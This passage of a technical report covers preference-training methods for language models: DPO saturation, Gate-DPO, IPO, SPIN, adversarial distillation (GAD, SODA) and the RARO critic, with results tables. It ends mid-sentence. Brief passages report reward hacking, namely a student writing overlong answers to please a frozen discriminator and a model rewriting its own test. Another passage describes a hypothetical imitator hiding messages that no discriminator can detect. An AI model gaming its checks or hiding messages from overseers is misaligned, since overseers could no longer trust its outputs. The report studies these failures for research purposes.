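| Change in log π(y_w) | Change in log π(y_l) | z at β = 0.1 | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| +50 | 0 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 0 | −50 | 5 | 0.007 |
| −20 | −70 | 5 | 0.007 |

A policy can therefore push the rejected answer's probability towards zero and almost stop learning from the pair before the preferred answer becomes any more likely. The preferred answer can even become less likely too.

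### Why preferred answers lose probability

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) measured changes in log-probability in Pythia-410M, a small language model, after DPO training on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. The log-probability of rejected answers fell by 26.4 on average, but that of preferred answers also fell, by 11.9. It fell by 27.6 for unrelated text and rose by 5.9 for the model's most likely outputs.

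Saturation can't be the original cause of the preferred answers losing probability, because most pairs were probably still contributing sizeable updates while that was happening. The margin grew by 14.5 on average, and at β = 0.1 a pair with that margin still has a coefficient of 0.19. Saturation does make the loss harder to reverse, because a pair whose coefficient has fallen close to zero does little to raise the probability of its preferred answer.

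Overlapping gradients are one reason DPO can make the preferred answer less likely. The preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l respond to the same prompt and often share words, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's. For example, if a model has two weights, and the gradient of log π(y_w) is (1, 0) and that of log π(y_l) is (2, 1), the DPO update moves the weights along the difference, (−1, −1). To first order, and leaving out the step size, log π(y_w) falls by 1 and log π(y_l) falls by 3, so the margin between them grows by 2.

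The softmax, which turns a model's raw outputs into probabilities that sum to 1, is another. Suppose three outputs have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, each set by its own adjustable number, and one gradient step of size 1 lowers the log-probability of the least likely output. The probabilities become 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.2%. The most likely output gains, and the middle one loses about half its probability even though the step did not target it. Mouiche and Bahi, following earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, call this the squeezing effect. They argue that it becomes destructive when training keeps lowering the probability of rejected answers that are already very unlikely.

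### A gate on the rejected answer

Their method, Gate-DPO, weakens the rejected answer's contribution when its probability is already low. For each pair, it follows these steps:

1. Compute the probability that the current policy gives to each token of the rejected answer.
2. Summarise these probabilities in one number s. The sequence-level version uses their geometric mean and the token-level version their 10th percentile.
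3. Compute a gate, g = σ(50(s − τ)), where the threshold τ is 0.10 for the sequence-level version and 0.005 for the token-level one.
4. Multiply the rejected answer's log-ratio by g inside the DPO loss, treating g as a constant when computing gradients.

The gate multiplies the rejected answer's gradient by g. It also shrinks the margin inside the sigmoid, so the coefficient falls more slowly. Since s can't be negative, g has a minimum of 0.007 in the sequence-level version and 0.44 in the token-level version. The table applies these minimums to a pair whose rejected answer has fallen by 50 while the preferred answer has not moved.

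| Method | z | Weight on the preferred answer | Weight on the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Token-level gate, g = 0.44 | 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.044 |
| Sequence-level gate, g = 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.49 | 0.003 |

Both gates restore the push on the preferred answer. But the token-level gate also pushes the rejected answer down more than six times as hard as DPO does at this point, because the recovered coefficient more than offsets the gate, so its benefit must come from the balance between the two pushes. In the two-weight example, a gate of 0.45 changes the update to (0.1, −0.45), which raises the preferred answer by 0.1 and lowers the rejected one by 0.25.

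A gate can also be too strong. In the same example, setting g = 0.25 raises the rejected answer by 0.75 and the preferred one by only 0.5. Mouiche and Bahi saw a mild form of this in LLaMA-7B, where rejected answers became slightly more likely under the token-level gate.

The saturation measurement averages βσ(−z) over the held-out pairs, using the gated margin where there was a gate. The table shows how far this average fell over the first 4,500 training examples for four models and two datasets.

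| Model and dataset | DPO | Sequence-level gate | Token-level gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, Anthropic-HH | 43.5% | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Qwen-0.5B, Anthropic-HH | 46.9% | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, Anthropic-HH | 16.2% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| LLaMA-7B, Anthropic-HH | 3.7% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Pythia-410M, UltraFeedback | 63.0% | 55.0% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-0.5B, UltraFeedback | 67.6% | 58.2% | 54.3% |
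| Qwen1.5-7B, UltraFeedback | 21.2% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| LLaMA-7B, UltraFeedback | 5.0% | 6.5% | 14.3% |

Gating slowed the decline in seven of the eight settings. But even under plain DPO, the average coefficient never fell by much more than two-thirds, while the worked example with z = 5 implies a fall of 99%. Because this is an average, some pairs may still have saturated. The average also falls when training goes well, since raising the probability of the preferred answer widens the margin too.

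With gating, preferred answers became more likely in all eight settings. For Pythia on UltraFeedback, their average change rose from −7.3 to +11.8, although gating only modestly reduced the decline in the coefficient. This suggests that most of the improvement came from weakening the rejected answer's pull, and a smaller part from delaying saturation.

Two rival methods help show where the benefit comes from. DPO-Shift weakens the rejected term equally for all pairs, while Cal-DPO adds terms that pull the two implicit rewards towards ½ and −½. The results are for Pythia on Anthropic-HH.

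| Method | Change in margin | Change in preferred answers | Change in unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence-level | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, token-level | 8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

The equal weakening barely helped, which supports choosing pairs by their current probabilities. But Cal-DPO did nearly as well as the gates without singling out unlikely answers, so a fixed target for each reward may be enough. The sizes of these changes are also uncertain. In a second set of runs with the same training budget, preferred answers fell by only 4.8 under DPO and rose by 3.5 to 3.9 with gating.

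The evidence that gating improves answers is weaker. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 judged gated models against ungated ones on 30 prompts and favoured the gated model in all 32 model comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. However, each win rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and the comparisons are not independent because they share prompts. The judges also chose whichever answer was closer in meaning to a reference answer, and both kinds of model often produced repetitive loops.

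### A margin with no upper limit

Azar, Rowland and colleagues had raised the opposite complaint in 2023, that DPO keeps widening the margin for too long. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, published in 2024, considers a pair in which annotators always prefer the same answer. Under any Bradley–Terry model, the best margin is then infinite, so the best policy gives the rejected answer zero probability. Raising β does not help, because an infinite margin stays infinite at any scale, so the KL term meant to hold the policy near the reference has no effect.

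Unanimous labels are common because most pairs have few labels. If 80% of people would prefer an answer, three annotators will all choose it 51% of the time, and a single annotator's label is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is less exposed to this problem because reward models underfit. The reward model's scores stay finite, so the KL term can still restrain the policy.

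Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), replaces the logarithm of the sigmoid with a squared error. Let h be the log-ratio difference, so that z = βh. The loss uses each label in both orders. The preferred answer's lead over the rejected one has a target of 1/β, and the rejected answer's lead over the preferred one, −h, has a target of 0. Adding the two squared errors gives, up to a constant and a factor of 2,

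IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.1, the target is h = 5. Training widens the margin when h is below 5 and narrows it when h is above 5. The next table compares the best h for a single pair under each loss.

| Share of annotators preferring y_w | Best h under DPO | Best h under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 11 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 4.9 |
| 1 | infinite | 5 |

Azar and colleagues tested the DPO and IPO losses on policies that choose among three actions. When one action beat both others in the data, DPO moved nearly all the probability to it at every value of β they tried. When an action had never won, DPO reduced its probability to nearly zero. IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as β rose. The tests used only a few preferences and no language model, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how much it matters at scale.

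### Two complaints about one sigmoid

At large margins, σ(−z) is close to e^(−z), which is tiny. Mouiche and Bahi object that a pair therefore soon has little influence on training. Azar and colleagues object that without opposing labels the margin has no stopping point, because σ(−z) is never zero. As in the paired GAN, the margin keeps growing ever more slowly, so it may seem to have settled in a short run even though it would grow much larger in an endless one. Azar and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can limit the overfitting.

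IPO removes the tail of the sigmoid, but it doesn't determine which answer should move. If the rejected answer falls by 5 and the preferred one doesn't change, the target is met and the gradient is zero. DPO's coefficient at that margin is still 0.38, so IPO can stop sooner than DPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the related objection that IPO controls the ratio between the two answers without keeping either one's probability close to the reference. The target does limit the damage. In Mouiche and Bahi's test on Pythia, preferred answers lost only 0.95 under IPO, and adding a gate turned this into a gain of about 1.

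A finite target also discards information about the strength of a preference. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO has the same target for every pair in the dataset, which amplifies the signal from pairs with a weak preference and dampens it for pairs with a strong one. This holds when each pair has one label, but when a pair has several, disagreement among them lowers the best margin, as in the table above.

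### SPIN, where the model's own answers lose

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), which needs only prompts with good reference answers, whereas DPO needs someone to choose the better answer. In each round, the current model answers the prompts, and training treats its answers as rejected and the reference answers as preferred. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), a toolkit for this kind of training, implements a round as ordinary DPO with a frozen copy of the current model as π_ref. At the end of the round, the trained model replaces the frozen copy.

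This is close to a paired GAN, since the reference answer always wins. Chen and colleagues describe the model being trained as the discriminator and its previous version as the generator. They rejected a linear loss because it has no lower bound and could drive the score of the model's own answers to minus infinity. With the logistic loss, the best score is the log density ratio, as in the paired GAN, and the best next model is

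p_next(y) ∝ p(y) × (p_data(y)/p(y))^(1/λ)

where p is the current model, p_data is the distribution of reference answers, and λ plays the role of DPO's β. At λ = 1, the best next model matches the data exactly. A smaller λ overshoots. Suppose the reference answers are A 60% of the time and B 40%, and the model writes each half the time. At λ = 0.1, the best next model writes A 98% of the time. If every round reached its optimum, any λ below ½ would make the error grow from round to round. Real rounds are short, and Chen and colleagues recommend raising λ as the model approaches the data.

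The signal fades because the gradients cancel, not because the sigmoid saturates. Each round begins with the policy equal to its reference, so z is 0 and the coefficient returns to ½ for every pair, however good the model has become. At the start of a round, the model's own samples contribute nothing on average, for the same reason that a baseline leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. The average gradient is therefore λ/2 times the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, which averages to zero once the model matches the data. Individual pairs still produce large gradients at that point, but these are noise around a mean of zero.

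Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 50,000 prompts from UltraChat200k, with reference answers from OpenAI models. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2 over four rounds. It gained 2.7 points in the first round, 1.3 in the second and about 1 in the last two together. Training for more epochs within the first round did not match the second round's score, so fresh rejected answers helped more than further passes over old ones. Chen and colleagues took the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was reaching its limit, but a plateau in benchmark scores doesn't establish that the model's answers matched the reference answers.

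Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* that the vanishing signal makes SPIN unstable. If the model's answer is identical to the reference answer, z is 0 for every policy, so the loss is constant and every policy is optimal. But if the answers are different texts drawn from the same distribution, the expected loss is lowest at the current policy, as Chen and colleagues proved, and moving away from it raises the loss.

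Wang and colleagues also point out that an implicit reward measures how much an answer's log-probability has changed, not how high it is. Suppose a reference answer rises from a log-probability of −100 to −90 while the model's own answer falls from −50 to −60. The reference answer has the higher reward, but the model is still far more likely to write its own. In their SPIN run, nearly half the samples had a higher reward but a lower log-probability.

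Their method, T-SPIN, makes two changes. It scores answers by log π alone, with no reference policy, and it adds a third answer, generated by the model before any self-play. A second loss term trains the model to prefer its recent answers to these original ones, so some signal remains when recent answers match the reference answers. However, this term pushes the model away from its original version rather than directly towards the data. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks, where Zephyr started at 38.56.

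| Round | SPIN | T-SPIN | T-SPIN without the third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.07 | 39.75 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 39.84 | 42.56 | 39.45 |
| 3 | 41.14 | 42.79 | 41.63 |
| 4 | 40.92 | 43.23 | 41.64 |
| 5 | 40.62 | 43.47 | 41.79 |

SPIN's overall decline after the third round is only half a point. Between the third and fifth rounds, its score on a test of general knowledge fell by about four points, while its score for following instructions rose by about eight. T-SPIN did not decline after the third round even without the third answer, so removing the reference policy may explain much of its stability. The third answer mainly raised scores, and most of that gain had appeared by the second round.

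## Adversarial distillation of language models

SPIN treats the reference answer as the winner of every pair and uses its policy as the critic. Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which Ye and colleagues used to imitate GPT-5-Chat, instead trains a separate discriminator alongside the student. The discriminator can therefore become too strong or too weak for the student, as it can in an image GAN.

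The simpler way to imitate a model that returns only text is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. The student then always continues text that the teacher wrote during training. When it writes a whole answer on its own, an early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike anything it trained on. With GAD, the student writes its own answers during training, and the discriminator scores them.

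### The training loop

Ye and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, and trained on them for three passes. The first pass was a warm-up. The student learned to predict the teacher's answers token by token, while the discriminator learned to score those answers above the student's. In the other two passes, each step used a batch of 256 prompts:

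1. The student writes eight answers to each prompt.
2. The discriminator gives each answer a single score, computed at its last token.
3. GRPO updates the student with these scores as rewards, and a weak KL penalty discourages it from drifting far from a reference model.
4. The discriminator takes a step on the Bradley–Terry loss, comparing each of the eight answers with the same teacher answer.

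A complete run has about 2,400 steps. With a 14-billion-parameter student, it took about 30 hours on 16 H100 chips.

### Why the reward is the raw score

Ye and colleagues define GAD as a game over one value:

V = mean of −log σ(margin)

Here the margin is the teacher's score minus the student's, so V is the discriminator's loss, the same loss as in a relativistic GAN. The discriminator minimizes V and the student maximizes it. As in any paired minimax game, the student's slope is then σ(−margin), which is only about 0.0025 at a margin of 6, so a student trained on V itself would get almost no signal from a confident discriminator.

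In practice, the student maximises its mean raw score, which has a slope of 1 at every margin. Ye and colleagues present this as the student's side of the game, but the two objectives are alike only in that both rise with the student's score. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) call the raw score a "non-saturating surrogate" for the game's objective.

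GRPO's division by the standard deviation would hide part of the difference between using −log σ(margin) and using the raw scores as rewards. Suppose again that the teacher's answer scores 0 and four student answers score −7, −6, −6 and −5. The values of −log σ(margin) are then between 0.0009 and 0.0067. After the division, they give advantages of about −1.0, −0.3, −0.3 and 1.7, compared with −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4 from the raw scores. The updates are the same size overall, but −log σ(margin) gives more of the weight to the best answer.

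Dividing by the standard deviation stops helping at larger margins. If all four scores fall by another 10, the standard deviation of the minimax rewards is about 0.0000001. That is smaller than the 0.000001 that many implementations add to the divisor, so the largest advantage drops to about 0.15. Advantages computed from the raw scores do not change.

Damani and colleagues multiply the discriminator's output by the result of a correctness check, so a raw score would be unsuitable. A correct answer that scored −5 would get a reward of −5, worse than the 0 for a wrong answer. They therefore need a nonnegative reward, and they also want it bounded because unbounded rewards can make policy-gradient estimates erratic. The discriminator's probability meets both conditions but has the sigmoid's flat tail.

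### Tests of the balance between student and discriminator

GPT-4o, the judge, wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then rated that answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's rating as a percentage of the sum of the two, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o. The table gives scores on held-out LMSYS-Chat prompts and the average over three other prompt sets. The students are models with 7 or 3 billion parameters (7B and 3B) from the open Qwen2.5 family.

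| Student | Training | LMSYS-Chat | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Fine-tuning only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| 7B | GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| 7B | GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7B | GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 7B | GAD with a 14B discriminator | 50.5 | 49.9 |
| 3B | Fine-tuning only | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| 3B | GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B | GAD with a 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |
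| 3B | GAD with cross-entropy loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |

In the run without the student's warm-up, both networks started from the original Qwen model. Ye and colleagues attribute the lower score to a discriminator that could easily distinguish the student from the teacher early on. The run without the discriminator's warm-up paired a fine-tuned student with a discriminator not yet trained to score its responses, and the student ended up slightly worse than one trained by fine-tuning alone. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up therefore hurt performance more than skipping the student's. This fits the use of raw scores as the reward, since a wide margin between the teacher's and student's scores does not by itself weaken the student's update.

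Replacing the Bradley–Terry loss with cross-entropy removed nearly all of GAD's advantage on the other tests. Cross-entropy compares each score with a fixed zero, so the discriminator must also learn the right overall level for each prompt. The Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain that level, and GRPO subtracts it anyway. This may be why the Bradley–Terry loss works better, though Ye and colleagues report only that it makes the discriminator's training more stable.

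All of these results are judges' scores. Ye and colleagues did not measure the student's gradient or the spread of scores among its eight answers, so the table can't show whether the critic in a bad run was flat, noisy or rewarding the wrong thing. They also kept the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length, which could hide a later decline.

Length may have affected the ratings too. On LMSYS-Chat, the 3B student averaged 438 tokens per answer after GAD and 318 after fine-tuning, while the teacher averaged 329. The judge's instructions listed "level of detail" among the qualities to rate. Human annotators also preferred GAD. In almost every pairing, they chose its answers in more than half of the comparisons and rejected them in fewer than 30%, but they may also favour detail.

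The frozen discriminator that led to reward hacking is clearer evidence of a particular fault, a lack of training on the kind of answers it had to score. Ye and colleagues had trained it for two epochs on answers from a student that had only been fine-tuned. After about 300 steps of training on its scores, the student was writing overlong answers, which the discriminator had never been trained to score low.

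A discriminator that keeps training can correct this kind of error. In Damani and colleagues' arithmetic task, the model began rewriting its own test around step 30, but the rate soon fell back to almost zero. They suggest that once the trick became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as a sign of the model's output.

### How often the scores are nearly flat

In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the spread of scores within groups, which Ye and colleagues had not done. They trained a 3B Qwen student with GAD for 1,500 steps and recorded the scores of 192,000 groups of eight answers. In about 8.5% of groups, the standard deviation of the scores was less than 0.15 times that of all scores at the same step. This share hardly changed during training.

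The Bradley–Terry loss can encourage flat groups. Suppose the teacher's answer beats four student answers by margins of 5, 6, 6 and 7. The mean loss is 0.0031, but it would be 0.0025 if all four margins were 6. Because the loss is convex, it is lowest for a given average margin when the student's answers have equal scores. The discriminator only has to score the teacher's answer highest, whereas GRPO needs scores that show which of the student's answers is best.

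Cui and colleagues made two changes to GAD. They added a small term to the discriminator's loss that pulls the sorted scores in each group towards the spacing of eight evenly spaced quantiles of a normal distribution. When training the student, they also raised the magnitude of each standardised score to the power 1.5, which gives the best and worst answers more weight. With both changes, fewer than 2% of groups had nearly flat scores, and all of those groups contained eight identical answers. The table shows the 3B student's score on LMSYS-Chat, with a Qwen model as judge.

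| Change to GAD | One adversarial epoch | Two adversarial epochs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.44 | 48.52 |
| Spread out the scores | 47.52 | 49.60 |
| Raise to the power 1.5 | 48.88 | 48.95 |
| Both | 50.19 | 50.27 |

Spreading out the scores made the student worse after one epoch and better after two, so flat groups were probably not the only problem. The spread also adds no information, because the extra term sets the gaps between ranks but not which answer should get which rank. Cui and colleagues found that the new rankings stayed the same under added noise more often, but wider gaps would have this effect even if the rankings were wrong. The improvement in judged scores is stronger evidence that the rankings were useful.

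GAD did much worse in competition mathematics. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a student model, Qwen3-4B, on text from a teacher, GPT-5.2. They compared GAD with methods in which the teacher grades the student's answers, either with one overall score or against a list of criteria. The table gives the percentage of AIME 2024 problems solved with and without the student's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering.

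| Training | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2 | 70.4 |
| GAD | 27.5 | 70.7 |
| Teacher gives an overall score | 62.5 | 72.5 |
| Teacher applies a list of criteria | 65.0 | 75.4 |

Hong and colleagues suggest that when the student starts far from the teacher, the discriminator quickly saturates and its scores barely distinguish the student's answers, but they did not measure those scores. In this report's terms, that is a flat critic, because GAD's raw reward has no sigmoid to saturate.

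The results with thinking only weakly support this explanation. The student then starts much closer to the teacher, which solves 80.8% of the problems, but GAD still adds almost nothing. Without thinking, GAD's average gain over four mathematics contests was 11% of the criteria method's gain, and with thinking it was 17%. Another explanation is that GPT-5.2 can check whether a solution is right, while GAD's discriminator would have to learn to do so from examples.

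### The score as a density ratio

Ma and colleagues worked out which score the discriminator should learn. Let τ(y) be the teacher's probability of writing answer y, and let q(y) be its probability under the distribution that supplies the losing answers. With no limit on the discriminator's flexibility, the best score is

score(y) = log τ(y) − log q(y) + c

where c is the same for every answer to the prompt. This is the result for paired GANs, with the teacher's answers in place of real images.

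The best score therefore varies among the student's answers whenever their density ratios do. The theorem assumes that the teacher and the source of losing answers could each write every answer, so the same text can sometimes win and sometimes lose, and its best score is in between. The pressure towards flat groups can still arise in training, where each prompt has only one teacher answer and the discriminator has to learn such distinctions from other prompts. It has little to learn them from if the teacher's answers never resemble the student's.

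The formula also explains which parts of the teacher's behaviour GAD copies. When q is the student's own distribution π, the student's average reward is a constant plus the mean of log τ − log π over its answers, which equals −KL(π‖τ). The student therefore approximately minimises the reverse KL, which penalises it only slightly for missing some of the teacher's answers. Ye and colleagues saw this pattern in a small test with ten possible outputs, where the teacher's distribution had several peaks and the student's could have only one. The GAD student concentrated on peaks it could reach, while a student trained by fine-tuning spread its probability over all of them.

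### Replaying old comparisons

The best score depends on q, so the right reward changes whenever the student does. A discriminator that trains only on the latest answers can also stop penalizing earlier mistakes, which the student may then repeat. Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of recent comparisons, each with a prompt, the teacher's answer and an earlier answer from the student. Half of every discriminator batch comes from this pool. The student still trains only on answers it has just written. RARO, covered in the next section, also has a replay buffer for its critic.

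Their example has two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher writes A 80% of the time and the current student writes it 20% of the time. Without a pool, the best score for A exceeds the best score for B by

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16 ≈ 2.77

Suppose that recent versions of the student wrote A half the time. With half the losing answers from the pool, A makes up 35% of them and B 65%. The gap is then

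log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) ≈ 2.01

The discriminator still scores A higher, but the student's latest change affects its scores less. When a group has only two distinct scores, this makes no difference to the student, because GRPO standardises both gaps to the same advantages. Ma and colleagues point out that the pool affects the student only when it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which requires at least three distinct scores.

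The pool also introduces a bias. Suppose the student has just reached the teacher's 80% but the pool still contains equal numbers of A and B. The gap would be zero without the pool but is 0.77 with it, so training pushes the student past the teacher. Ma and colleagues prove that a pool makes the learned reward more accurate if it reduces the random error by more than the bias it adds, but their experiments don't measure either quantity. The bias should be short-lived, since the pool's 4,096 comparisons cover only about 16 steps of a run with 748 adversarial updates. For the same reason, the pool can't be used to retrain the discriminator on mistakes from much earlier in training.

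The comparison between the method and GAD covered two students and used three language models as judges. Both methods received the same amount of discriminator training. The table gives average scores over four sets of prompts.

| Student | Judge | Fine-tuning only | GAD | GAD with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
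| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The pool added between 1 and 2 points in every row. It also helped in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, though these are not independent tests because the judges rated the same answers. GAD's advantage over fine-tuning was less consistent. For the Qwen student, it ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points depending on the judge, so differences of about a point in Ye and colleagues' tests might change under another judge.

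Ma and colleagues also tracked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a new student answer. These figures come from one run of each method.

| Discriminator accuracy | GAD | GAD with the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.894 | 0.903 |
| Standard deviation over training | 0.087 | 0.068 |
| Lowest value | 0.414 | 0.461 |
| Times below 0.5 | 6 | 1 |

The discriminator was steadier with the pool, but each discriminator scored a different student's answers, so differences between the students may explain some of the change. To compare the discriminators directly, Ma and colleagues had both final versions score the same 1,024 answers. The two discriminators' rankings within each group had an average correlation of 0.80, so the pool changed which answers earned the most reward. The comparison does not show that the changed rankings produced the better students.

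The accuracy figures also allow a rough estimate of how much the minimax objective would have saturated. If the discriminator's probabilities were well calibrated, its mean accuracy of 0.894 implies an average σ(−margin) between about 0.11 and 0.19. The student would then have lost most but not nearly all of its slope. An overconfident discriminator would have left it with less. GAD's margins after a successful warm-up may therefore usually be well below the 6 in the earlier example.

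### Fixed pairs in place of a discriminator

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, object that if GAD's discriminator becomes too strong, "the reward signal saturates and gradients vanish". They did not test this claim, and for a raw-score reward it holds only if the scores become flat. *SODA* instead removes the discriminator. The student answers every prompt once before any training. It then has a brief warm-up on the teacher's answers, after which DPO trains it to prefer the teacher's answer to its own earlier answer.

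SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, by 0.9 points on average. Training a 7B student took about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27% less memory. Rejected answers worked better when they came from the student itself. A 3B Qwen student scored 49.2 with its own rejected answers and 48.0 with those from a different model. Replacing the rejected answers with new ones after 100 steps lowered the score to 48.5, and replacing them after 200 steps lowered it to 47.8.

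This is the opposite of SPIN's result, where new rejected answers in each round raised the score. Chen, Wang and colleagues explain that the student's later answers are closer to the teacher's, so the contrast is weaker. They also think fading gradients are useful, because DPO's coefficient shrinks as the student moves away from its old answers, and the slower training keeps the student from going too far. Mouiche and Bahi treated the same shrinking coefficient as a fault. Old answers may be enough for SODA because the gap it has to close is large and obvious. Chen, Wang and colleagues expect the method to work less well for students nearly as capable as the teacher, because these students' answers may sometimes be better than the teacher's.

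### Moving the learner or the demonstrator

GAD's warm-up narrows the gap by moving the student towards the teacher, which works only if the student can get closer. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an article on training models to answer as people do, gives an example of a model that can't. In the example, people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given, but the imitator can't. The discriminator can check whether a grid is a valid solution, so it identifies the imitator every time.

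Arbital counts this as a benefit of adversarial training because it makes the failure obvious to the developers, but it does not help the imitator learn. If the discriminator checks only whether the whole grid is right, all the imitator's attempts get the same score and every GRPO advantage is zero. A discriminator that gave higher scores to grids with more correct rows would still give the imitator a direction for improvement, even if it also caught every attempt.

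A learned discriminator might not check solutions at all. Damani and colleagues trained one model to fix bugs using only the discriminator's score, without running the tests. The model learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but its fixes did not become more accurate. Every example shows the size of the edit but not whether it is correct. A discriminator can also miss a difference entirely. In a hypothetical example from Arbital, an imitator produces ordinary-looking cat drawings containing hidden messages that no available discriminator can detect.

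In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, written when GANs were new, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposes having the demonstrator also adapt to the learner. In his game, Arthur is the AI system in training, Hugh is a human who can do the task, and Eva tries to tell their work apart. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, as in an ordinary GAN. Hugh must always complete the task, but he tries to do so in a way that Eva will mistake for Arthur's.

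Suppose the task is to explain a proof. Hugh might normally skip steps he finds obvious, and when Arthur tries to do the same, he produces nonsense, so Eva can easily tell their explanations apart. In Christiano's game, Hugh would start writing out every step because Arthur can imitate that more easily, and the demonstrations would remain correct.

The method can teach Arthur only what lies in the "intersection" of the two players' abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection contains no way of moving, although each of them can move. More precisely, training fails when Eva can divide the successful ways of doing the task into two sets, one that Arthur can't reach and one that Hugh can't reach. This argument assumes that Eva can recognise success and that all three players have had time to adjust. Christiano also notes that experiments with GANs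 had shown a need to keep Eva and Arthur roughly equal in strength, so his proposal doesn't remove the problem of balance.

In Sudoku, the demonstrator, Hugh, can make his solution easier to learn only if he submits his working. A proper puzzle has only one solution, so the finished grid alone has no easier version. If he includes his working, he can replace leaps of insight with a long series of simple eliminations, which Arthur may be able to learn. If so, Arthur can eventually solve the puzzle.

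GAD has no equivalent of Hugh's adjustment, because Ye and colleagues collected the teacher's answers before training and never changed them. A language-model teacher could in principle see the student's attempts and then write a correct answer in a style the student could manage. Hong and colleagues' criteria method adapts the grading in a similar way, by having GPT-5.2 read the student's current answers before writing the criteria. It does so because a criterion that every answer fails, like the whole-grid check in Sudoku, gives the student nothing to learn from.

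## RARO: a reasoning critic that may declare a tie

GAD's discriminator gives each answer a numerical score, so the student's answers can receive different rewards even when the teacher wins every comparison. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) instead built a critic that reasons in writing and then gives only a verdict. Their method, RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), is designed for tasks with plenty of expert answers but no program to check new ones.

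In RARO, one language model is both the policy and the critic. As the policy, it reads a question, reasons and answers. As the critic, it reads the question with two answers, one from an expert and one from the policy, and reasons about which is the expert's. In one example, the task is to make 24 from 20, 45, 10 and 23. The critic works out that one expression equals 24 and the other 87, and picks the one that equals 24. The expert answers don't include reasoning, so the policy has to develop its own.

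### The reward rules

Cai and colleagues first derived a simpler critic that reads one answer and labels it "expert" or "policy". The critic earns 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The policy earns 1 when the critic labels its answer "expert" and 0 otherwise. If r is the probability that the critic labels an answer "expert", these rewards train the critic to maximise

mean of r over expert answers − mean of r over policy answers

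A WGAN critic maximises the same difference between means, but with a limit on its slope. Here the only limit is that r must lie between 0 and 1. The best critic therefore sets r to 1 for any answer experts write more often than the policy, and to 0 for any answer they write less often. A nearly correct answer and a nonsensical one both get a reward of 0 if experts would write neither.

Rewarding correct labels can also slow the critic's recovery from its mistakes. If it gives the correct label with probability σ(z), the slope of its expected reward with respect to z is σ(z)σ(−z). At a 1% chance of being correct, that slope is about 0.01, while cross-entropy would give 0.99.

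The final method compares two answers, as a relativistic GAN does, and lets the critic declare a tie.

| Critic's choice | Policy's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.6 | 0.55 (0.5 for poetry) |
| The expert's answer | 0 | 1 |

GRPO trains both roles in the same batch, with groups of 16 and without dividing by the standard deviation.

### How equal verdicts starve the policy

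Suppose the critic must always choose, and each of the policy's answers fools it with probability ε, independently of the others. All 16 answers in a group then get the same reward with probability

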